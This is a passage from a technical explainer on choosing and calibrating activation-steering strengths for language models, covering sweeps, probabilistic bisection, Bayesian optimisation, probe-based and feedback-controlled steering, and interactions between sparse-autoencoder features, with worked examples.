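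Binary search also cannot recover if a misleading average sends it into the wrong half of the interval. Heyman and Vandeputte averaged 200 responses per test, so a serious early mistake is unlikely, but mistakes are more likely in the last few steps, which compare strengths whose true coherence hardly differs.

### From a sweep to a chosen level

None of these rules lets a user request a particular amount of the behaviour. In a side experiment, Fang and colleagues subtracted a feature for verifying an answer in several ways, and the number of such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. A developer who wanted 11 checks would need the response curve. The simplest approach is to measure the curve and read it backwards:

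1. Fix the behaviour score, the coherence floor and a set of calibration prompts.
2. Run the same prompts at every strength, and record both the score and the text quality.
3. Discard strengths where the quality is below the floor, and keep one monotonic stretch.
4. Fit a smooth or non-falling curve to the remaining scores.
5. Find the strength at which the fitted curve reaches the target.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 5, 12, 35, 70 and 88% of responses at strengths 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the text stays acceptable throughout. A target of 50% lies between the third and fourth points, and a straight line between them gives

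$$\alpha_{50} = 4 + \frac{50 - 35}{70 - 35}\times(6-4) \approx 4.9$$

Isotonic regression would leave these rates unchanged, because they already rise at every step. If noise had produced a dip, the fitted curve would be flat there, and every strength in the flat section would have the same estimated level. The smallest of those strengths would then be the sensible choice, because it disturbs the model least.

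A logistic fit assumes that the log-odds of the behaviour follow a straight line. For these data, with 100 responses at each strength, the best line is

$$\log\frac{S}{1-S} = -3.19 + 0.66\,\alpha$$

It also crosses 50% at 4.9. The two methods differ more near the ends of the range.

An error in the measured rate becomes an error in the strength, and its size depends on the slope of the curve:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\alpha_t) \approx \frac{\mathrm{SE}(S)}{|S'(\alpha_t)|}$$

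With 100 responses, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The curve rises by 17.5 points per unit of strength near that rate, so the standard error in strength is 5/17.5, or about 0.3 units. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Target | Strength by interpolation | Strength by logistic fit | Slope (points per unit) | Standard error of the rate (points) | Error in strength |
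|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| 90% | none | 8.2 | – | – | – |

The error in strength is largest for the 10% target, where the curve is flattest, so an error of 0.86 units changes the rate by only 3 points. A flat curve is more of a problem at the top of the range, where an extra half unit of strength adds little of the behaviour but may considerably damage the text.

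Interpolation is somewhat more accurate than the table suggests, because it combines two measured points whose errors partly cancel. For the 50% target, the error falls to 3.4 points, or 0.19 units, if the curve is nearly straight between strengths 4 and 6. Reducing the error to 0.1 units would take about 800 responses at a single strength near the target.

For a target of 90%, interpolation gives no answer, because the highest measured rate is 88%. The logistic fit gives 8.2, but only because the formula assumes that the rate eventually approaches 100%. When some responses break down before others start to show the behaviour, the true ceiling is lower. A more flexible curve has its own floor $L$ and ceiling $U$:

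$$S(\alpha) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+e^{-b(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_0 + \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{t-L}{U-t}$$

If the ceiling is 75%, the second formula correctly has no solution for a target of 80%, because no strength would reach it. But it has four constants to estimate, two more than the first formula, and five strengths are barely enough for that.

### Probabilistic bisection

Most responses in a full sweep fall far from the target, which is wasteful when many features have to reach the same level. McKenzie and colleagues faced this when they set each feature's strength to give an average on-topic score of 30. Using one strength for all features worked poorly, because it produced gibberish with some features and had little effect with others, which made self-corrections rarer.

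McKenzie and colleagues approximated these thresholds with probabilistic bisection. Ordinary bisection halves the interval after each test and assumes that every answer is correct. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) describes a version that starts with a probability distribution over where the solution lies and updates it after each noisy answer. This version needs only the sign of each result, which for steering means "too weak" or "too strong". *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) restricts the problem to functions with a single root, so the response curve must cross the target level exactly once.

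*Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) gives the rule. Each step tests the median of the current distribution. It then multiplies the density by $2p$ on the side that the answer favours and by $2(1-p)$ on the other side, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct.

Take the interval from 0 to 10, with every strength equally likely at first and answers that are correct 70% of the time. The first test is at 5. If the answer is "too weak", the probability above 5 rises to 0.7 and the probability below 5 falls to 0.3. The new median is the point where the total reaches one half:

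$$0.3 + 0.14\,(\alpha - 5) = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx 6.4$$

Ordinary bisection would have moved to 7.5 and ruled out everything below 5. Here, if the next answer is "too strong", the median moves back to 5.4. A second "too strong" moves it to 4.3, below the starting point, so the later answers have outweighed the first.

The weak point is the assumption that $p$ is the same at every strength. In the worked example with a target of 50%, suppose each test is a single response, which counts as "too strong" if it shows the behaviour. At strength 6, 70% of responses show the behaviour, so the answer is correct 70% of the time, but at strength 5 both figures fall to about 52.5%. Answers become less reliable as the search approaches the target, and an update that still uses $p = 0.7$ gives too narrow a distribution.

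Frazier and colleagues solve this by repeating the test at the same strength until the answer is trustworthy. They add 1 for each "too strong", subtract 1 for each "too weak", and stop when the total after $m$ answers is at least as far from zero as

$$k_m = \sqrt{2m\,\big(\ln(m+1) - \ln\gamma\big)}$$

The decision is then wrong with probability at most $\gamma/2$. For 90% reliability, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the test needs at least eight answers, all in the same direction. In the example, it would take roughly 75 responses at strength 6 and roughly 8,500 at strength 5.

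It isn't worth generating 8,500 responses to learn that strength 5 is slightly too strong, so a researcher can cap the number of responses per test. If the test is still undecided after 400 responses, the measured rate must be between 40 and 60%, which may be close enough to the target. Frazier and colleagues also point out that getting stuck can be a good sign, because it means the search has found the target.

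Frazier and colleagues prove that the error of probabilistic bisection shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of responses, so, as usual, halving the error takes about four times as many responses. The method does save the effort of measuring parts of the curve that don't matter for the target.

### Why single responses lead to the wrong level

A search that judges one response at a time can settle on the wrong strength, however long it runs, unless each judgment is correct more than half the time. This condition holds if the scores scatter symmetrically around their mean, as with normally distributed noise, but fails for bimodal scores such as McKenzie and colleagues'.

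If on-topic responses score 90 and derailed ones score 0, an average of 30 requires one-third of the responses to stay on topic. But the search only checks whether each response scores above or below 30, so it settles at the strength where half the responses score above 30 and the average is 45. Any other target between 0 and 90, such as 10 or 80, would lead to the same strength, because the same responses would score above it.

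Repeating the test makes this worse. At a strength where 40% of responses stay on topic, the average score is 36, so the steering is slightly too weak. But 60% of single responses score 0 and count as "too strong", so repetition builds up evidence for weakening the steering when it should be strengthened. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem, since single responses can locate only the 50% point, not a target of 20%.

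The remedy is to average a batch of responses and compare the average with the target. If the target is 30, the average of a batch of ten exceeds it when at least four responses stay on topic. Half of all such batches reach four when about 35% of all responses stay on topic, which corresponds to a mean of 32. Larger batches generally bring this mean even closer to the target.

Stochastic approximation avoids the problem without batches, because it uses the size of each score and not just its sign. For an on-topic score $s_n$, which falls as steering gets stronger, the update is

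$$\alpha_{n+1} = \alpha_n + a_n\,(s_n - t)$$

where the step size $a_n$ shrinks over time. The updates balance out when the mean equals $t$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The difficulty is choosing the step sizes, and Frazier and colleagues warn that a poor choice slows the method down.

### When Bayesian optimisation fits better

Bisection works only if each result shows whether to raise or lower the strength. It fails when a developer is looking for the peak of a combined score, because a score of 0.4 at strength 8 doesn't show whether the peak is at a higher or lower strength. It also fails when several features have separate strengths. A grid search is hardly practical in that case, because eight features with five strengths each give 390,625 combinations.

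In Bayesian optimisation, the statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every setting and the uncertainty of each prediction. The optimiser tests a setting where the predicted score is high or the uncertainty is large, updates the model, and repeats. In the Eiffel Tower study, the experimenters scored one response to one prompt at each step, because averaging many responses would have wasted effort on poor settings. Every fifth step, they retested the setting with the best predicted score, because the best observed score might have been luck. Their combined score was often exactly zero, which gives the optimiser no direction for improvement, so in those cases they added a small penalty based on repetition and on how improbable the text was under the unsteered model.

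The method can also aim for a chosen level. With several features, many combinations may give the same behaviour score, and the developer can look for the one with the best text:

$$\max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k} Q(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k) = t$$

It is tempting to minimise the squared distance between each response's score and the target instead, but with mixed outputs this goes badly wrong. Suppose the behaviour score is 90 with probability $\pi$ and 0 otherwise, and the target is 30. The expected squared distance is

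$$\pi\,(90-30)^2 + (1-\pi)\,(0-30)^2 = 900 + 2700\,\pi$$

This is smallest at $\pi = 0$, so the optimiser would select no steering as the best way to reach an average of 30. The Gaussian process should model the score itself, and its predicted mean should be compared with the target.

Bayesian optimisation is less useful for one feature with a monotonic response. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* notes that a Gaussian process does not in general have a unique root. The fitted curve may cross the target level several times even though the true curve crosses it once.

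### Checking the level on unseen prompts

The developer chose the strength to match the calibration data, so can't use those data to measure how accurate it is. The developer has to test it on new prompts, because new responses to the old prompts tend to be like the earlier ones. The developer fixes the strengths for several targets in advance, generates responses to the new prompts at each strength, and compares the achieved level with the requested one. The table continues the worked example with invented results from 100 new responses per target.

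| Requested | Strength | Achieved | Difference (points) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 18% | −2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 44% | −6 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 70% | −10 | 4.8 |

The standard error combines the uncertainty of the original sweep with that of the new measurement. For the 50% target, these are 3.4 and 5 points, which combine to 6 points. Collecting more validation responses reduces only the second, so even with 400 of them the standard error would be 4.2 points.

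Testing only the 20% target would have suggested that the calibration was fine. Across all three targets, the achieved level is about 88% of the requested one, as expected if roughly one response in eight fails at every strength. If the new prompts needed stronger steering instead, the largest gap should be at 50%, where the curve is steepest. The pattern is only suggestive at this sample size, because just one of the three differences exceeds twice its standard error.

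Real data from McKenzie and colleagues allow this comparison for only one target. In their main experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, first attempts averaged 26.3 against a target of 30. This is much closer than the 45 that a search based on single responses would give if scores were either 0 or 90, so the researchers presumably averaged several responses per test. But 26.3 is an average over many features, so overshoots on some may have cancelled out shortfalls on others. For using one feature as a dial, the average absolute error for each feature and target is more useful, together with the share of acceptable responses at each strength.

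## Does a calibrated strength hold for new prompts, models and combinations?

Calibration produces one number, but the strength that a behaviour needs varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose an activation already contains an amount $x$ of the feature, and the behaviour appears once that amount reaches a threshold $\tau$. The strength needed is then

$$\alpha = \tau - x$$

Both quantities on the right depend on the prompt. Before any steering, a question about Paris probably activates an Eiffel Tower feature more than a question about tax does, and some questions are easier to answer with a mention of the tower than others. These differences could explain why the Eiffel Tower model needed a strength of 8 for one prompt and 11 for another. Both quantities also change during a response, because every new token changes the activation, and text that has started on a topic tends to stay on it. For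 inputs that steering moves the wrong way, increasing the strength makes the result worse.

Clamping sets the amount of the feature directly, so it removes the differences in $x$ but not those in $\tau$, which depend on how the later layers and the text respond. Most rules for adapting the strength have the same limitation, since they also use only the activations.

### From one model to another

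A raw coefficient transfers badly between models because their activations differ so much in size. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, scale the strength by the SAE's mean non-zero activation on reference texts. With $\bar z_m$ for this mean in model $m$,

$$\alpha_m = \frac{\alpha_{\text{ref}}}{\bar z_{\text{ref}}}\,\bar z_m$$

Their reference model is GPT-2, where a strength of 5 worked best and the mean activation was 1.792. In Gemma-3-1B the mean is about 280, so the converted strength is

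$$\alpha = \frac{5}{1.792}\times 280 \approx 781$$

They report 792, presumably because 280 is rounded. Measuring the mean only requires running the model on some reference texts, while a search requires generating and scoring responses at every candidate strength.

The method steers with many features at once. Joshi and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on texts about medicine, finance or law with its average on Wikipedia passages. The feature with the largest increase gets the full strength, features with smaller increases get proportionally less, and the rest get nothing. The behaviour score measures how similar the output is to texts on the chosen topic. The table shows how much steering raised that score at the best strength found by a search and at the converted strength.

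| Model | Best strength in the search | Converted strength | Gain at best strength | Gain at converted strength | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 93% |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 99.5% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the conversion recovers at least 93% of the best gain, but it is only really tested on the two Gemma models. GPT-2 is the reference, and Pythia's activations are so similar in size to GPT-2's that its converted strength is also 5. The 93% comes from GPT-2, where the two strengths are identical, so the missing 7% can't be due to the conversion and is more likely variation between runs.

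The converted strengths for Gemma were inaccurate despite the high percentages. One was 58% above the best strength in the search and the other was 41% below it. These errors barely reduced the gains because a response curve is flat near its peak, but they would matter much more for a target level on the steep part of the curve. In the worked example of calibration, where a strength of 4.9 gives the behaviour in 50% of responses, a strength 58% too high would give it in about 85%, and one 41% too low in about 22%. The conversion is therefore a good way to choose the range for a sweep in a new model, but the sweep is still necessary.

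The SAE's overall mean may be a worse guide for a single feature, because features differ in how strongly they typically activate. The layer also matters, since a strength of 5 had a large effect at several layers of GPT-2 but none at the last.

The topic score doesn't measure coherence. Joshi and colleagues count GPT-2's financial text at strength 5 as a success, but only 7.8% of its two-word sequences were distinct, so the text must have been very repetitive. They also report much higher perplexity at the settings with the best topic scores. They used models with 70 million to 2.6 billion parameters and leave open whether the conversion works in frontier models.

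### Solving for the strength with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether a concept is present. If the probe is linear, one can calculate exactly how far to push each activation to get a chosen reading. Let the probe's log-odds be

$$g(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

so that its estimated probability is $1/(1+e^{-g(h)})$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation changes the log-odds to

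$$g(h + \alpha d) = g(h) + \alpha\,(w \cdot d)$$

For a target probability $p^*$, the log-odds have to reach $g^* = \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$. Solving for the strength gives

$$\alpha = \frac{g^* - g(h)}{w \cdot d}$$

If the steering direction is the probe's own direction, scaled to length 1, the denominator is $\|w\|$. With $\|w\| = 0.5$ and a target of 90% (log-odds of 2.2), a prompt with log-odds of −2.3 needs a strength of 9, and one with log-odds of 1.2 needs a strength of 2. If the reading is already above the target, the rule adds no steering.

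In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule from earlier work using probes for concepts such as sarcasm, hate speech and positive sentiment. They steered at many layers in turn, aiming for a probe probability of 99.99% to add the concept, or 0.01% to remove it. The median strength per layer was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the concept and direction, but the largest was 249, so no single strength could have produced the same probability everywhere.

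The probe reached its target in 100% of cases, as the algebra guarantees, but the effect on the text was much smaller. Gao and colleagues steered 300 responses to neutral prompts about films and had a judge model grade the strength of the target sentiment from 1 to 10. Among the 160 cases with valid outputs under every method, the average rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it. In another example, they steered toward hate speech and the model wrote that understanding diverse perspectives makes society more inclusive. A probe can therefore give a concept a very high probability when the text barely expresses it or expresses its opposite.

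The calculation calibrates the probe's reading and not the behaviour, because it stops at the layer where the probe reads the activation and includes neither the later layers nor the text. To calibrate the behaviour, a developer would have to measure the behaviour score at several values of $p^*$ and use that curve to find the $p^*$ for a desired score. This could be worthwhile if the probe reading needed varies less between prompts than the raw strength needed. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, because they aimed only for the extremes.

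They also steered along probe directions instead of SAE features. The general formula works for a decoder direction as long as $w \cdot d$ is positive, but if the probe and the feature are nearly perpendicular, the denominator is close to zero and the required strength is very large.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures the gap between a target and the current state and uses it to set the next correction. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the standard industrial version to steering. At layer $k$, the gap $r_k$ is a difference-of-means vector that points from the unwanted behaviour to the wanted one, computed after any steering at earlier layers. The steering vector is

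$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The proportional term, scaled by $K_p$, corrects the current gap. On its own it tends to leave some of the gap, because the correction shrinks as the gap does, and if the model keeps pulling the activation back, the correction and the pull balance before the gap closes. The integral term, scaled by $K_i$, adds up earlier gaps, so its correction grows while a gap persists and can overshoot. The derivative term, scaled by $K_d$, reduces the correction when the gap is closing quickly.

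Suppose the gaps at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the proportional, integral and derivative constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is $1 + 0.1 \times (4+2) + 0.05 \times (1-2) = 1.55$, compared with 1 from the proportional term alone. In Qwen2.5-3B, Nguyen and colleagues found, as expected, that the proportional term alone left part of the gap. Adding the integral term removed the rest but overshot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

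The full controller reduced toxicity modestly more than a comparable method that used only the proportional term. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of toxic responses fell from 4.17% to 0.51% with the full controller and to 0.68% with the simpler method, and each method's results varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs. In Llama-3-8B, the share was 5.80% without steering, 1.21% with the simpler method and 0.72% with the full controller.

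The controller's feedback runs from layer to layer and uses averages over training prompts, so every new prompt gets the same vectors. The controller corrects for how the average activation drifts through the model, but it doesn't increase the strength for prompts that need more steering or adjust it during a response. Its directions also don't come from an SAE. A controller for the behaviour itself would need to score the text while the model writes it, which is slower and, with a judge model, noisy.

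### Weaker steering where less is needed

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, do adapt the strength to the current activation. With $\mu$ for a difference-of-means vector, the steering strength is proportional to

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa\cos(h,\mu)}}$$

where $\cos(h,\mu)$ measures how well the activation already aligns with the wanted direction and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the strength responds. With $\kappa = 5$ (an invented value), an activation with a cosine of −0.2 gets a factor of 0.88, one with a cosine of 0 gets 0.5, and one with a cosine of 0.2 gets only 0.12.

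A low cosine doesn't always mean that a prompt needs steering, because a question on an unrelated subject can also have a low cosine. Dalili and colleagues add a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike the reference prompts used to build the steering method. If the gate starts reducing the strength at the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity, a prompt at the 95th percentile gets half the usual strength, and a prompt less familiar than every reference prompt gets no steering.

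They tested the method on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 45.1% to 82.8%, while the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. Removing the alignment factor made answers less informative, which suggests that the factor prevents some oversteering. A simpler gate kept scores on mathematics and general knowledge close to normal with all four steering methods tested, but lowered the combined measure of truth and informativeness by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

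These experiments also used contrasting examples rather than SAE features. Clamping an SAE feature has a similar effect to the alignment factor, since the push $c - f(h)$ shrinks as the feature becomes more active. But clamping has no equivalent of the gate, so clamping to a high value pushes hard on an unrelated prompt, where the feature is inactive. Neither the factor nor the gate sets the behaviour to a chosen level, so a developer who wants 50% would still have to calibrate the overall strength with both in place.

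### Changing the strength within a response

Constant steering can break down because the model is pushed again at every token, even after the text has taken up the behaviour. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested a strength that decays over the response, using single SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

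$t$ counts the generated tokens from zero, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the strength falls. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so almost all of the steering happens in the first few tokens.

Xie steered two models on school mathematics problems, using features associated with step-by-step reasoning. At a constant strength of 600, the smaller model repeated the word "Since". When the strength decayed, the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.8% without steering to 16.8%, and the larger model's rose from 22.3% to 49.1%. Slow decay, with $k$ at 1 or 2, worked less well than decay with $k$ at 3 or 4.

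However, adding a single word to the prompt worked almost as well. The smaller model scored 16.4% with "Since", and the larger one scored 48.7% with "to". Eight worked examples in the prompt did much better than either approach, at 27.2% and 69.6%. The feature seems to have mainly influenced how the answer began, and the model then continued from its own text.

The steering has almost disappeared by the second sentence. That is enough for a behaviour that a good opening can start, but less promising for controlling how formal a long answer is. For tasks that apply to the whole response, Xie kept the strength constant. One feature made the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B write in capital letters in 81.6% of cases, compared with 70.1% for a direct instruction. A schedule that falls to a low but non-zero strength might combine the two approaches, though Xie didn't test one.

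Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, adjust the steering at each token by changing the number of layers they steer. Their method increases the model's attention to the instruction in a prompt by scaling the instruction's "keys", the vectors that the model compares with vectors from later tokens to distribute its attention. It doesn't use SAE features.

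The scaling factor is an awkward dial. Multiplying a key by $c$ multiplies its attention score by $c$, and the softmax then exponentiates that score. Suppose one instruction token has a score of 6, and the rest of the context has a combined weight of $e^8$. The token's share of attention is

$$\frac{e^{6c}}{e^{6c} + e^{8}}$$

which is 12% at $c = 1$, 73% at $c = 1.5$ and 98% at $c = 2$. A modest change in the factor can therefore act almost like an on/off switch. If the score is negative, increasing the factor even reduces the token's share.

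Kang and Kim keep the factor fixed and vary the layers instead. Before the response starts, they steer each layer alone to see how much it disturbs the model's attention, and rank the layers by the result. At each token, they then follow these steps:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering.
2. Steer all layers and find the new most likely token.
3. Accept the steered prediction if the unsteered model gave that token at least a set fraction of the probability of its own favourite.
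4. Otherwise, drop the less sensitive half of the layers and try again, until a prediction passes or no layers remain.

In a model with 32 layers, the number of steered layers can fall from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Dropping the most sensitive layers first worked less well, because steering the remaining layers was often too weak to change the chosen token. The amount of steering therefore depends on which layers are steered as well as how many.

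With the method, the model met every requirement on 78.8% of prompts in IFEval, a test of instruction following, up from 73.5%. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, correct formatting rose from 79.2% to 99.1% and correct answers rose from 82.7% to 86.9%. An older attention-steering method matched the formatting score, but only 48.1% of its answers were correct.

An SAE feature normally belongs to one layer, so a developer steering with it can't vary the number of layers. The developer could use similar features from several layers, as the Eiffel Tower experimenters did, but would have to check that adding layers produces a gradual effect. The acceptance test allows only tokens that were already fairly likely without steering, so it would probably reject most attempts to bring the Eiffel Tower into a list of business ideas.

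### Using several features together

A strength calibrated for one feature may also stop working when another feature is active. Suppose 20% of responses show a behaviour without steering, feature A alone adds 30 percentage points, and feature B alone adds 20. If the effects simply added up, both together would give 70%. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ equal to 1 when a feature is on and 0 when it is off, a model with an interaction is

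$$S = 20 + 30\,x_A + 20\,x_B + b\,x_A x_B$$

If the measured score with both features is 55%, then $b = -15$. Feature A now contributes 15 points instead of 30, so its earlier calibration no longer applies.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. They took 16 SAE features that an earlier project had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B. Switching each one on or off gives 65,536 combinations, of which they tested 1,024 on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted two models to half of the tested combinations and checked them on the other half. One model adds up the features' separate effects, and the other also has a term for each of the 120 pairs.

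| Model of the combined effect | Rank correlation with measured results | Ordering error | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.587 | 0.144 | 64% |
| Separate effects and pairs | 0.779 | 0.061 | 39% |

The ordering error counts pairs of combinations that the fitted model ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on large differences. Adding up separate effects predicts only roughly which combinations work best. Including pairwise terms improves the predictions considerably but leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. Some of that presumably comes from interactions among three or more features, and some from estimating 137 constants from only 512 combinations. The results also differed between subjects, so a combination that works well for one kind of question may work poorly for another.

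Interactions were much weaker when Ma and colleagues removed features that were already active instead of adding new ones. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the rank correlation was 0.978 using separate effects alone and 0.996 when pairs were included. Features that combine almost additively in normal text can therefore interact strongly during steering. But the two experiments used different features and tasks, so steering may not explain the whole difference.

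Two features can show an interaction in the score without interfering with each other inside the model. If the unsteered rate is 50% and each feature adds 2 to the log-odds, either one alone raises the rate to 88%. Both together raise it only to 98%, because a rate can't exceed 100%, even though their effects add exactly in log-odds. Fitting the combined effect in log-odds could remove interactions of this kind and make the remaining ones easier to estimate.

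Ma and colleagues switched each steering feature fully on or off, so their results don't show how interactions between features change with strength. Two features might combine well at low strengths but break the text at higher ones, even if each is safe alone. A developer can measure a full grid of strengths for two features, but for 16 they have to rely on a fitted model and check the chosen setting on new prompts.
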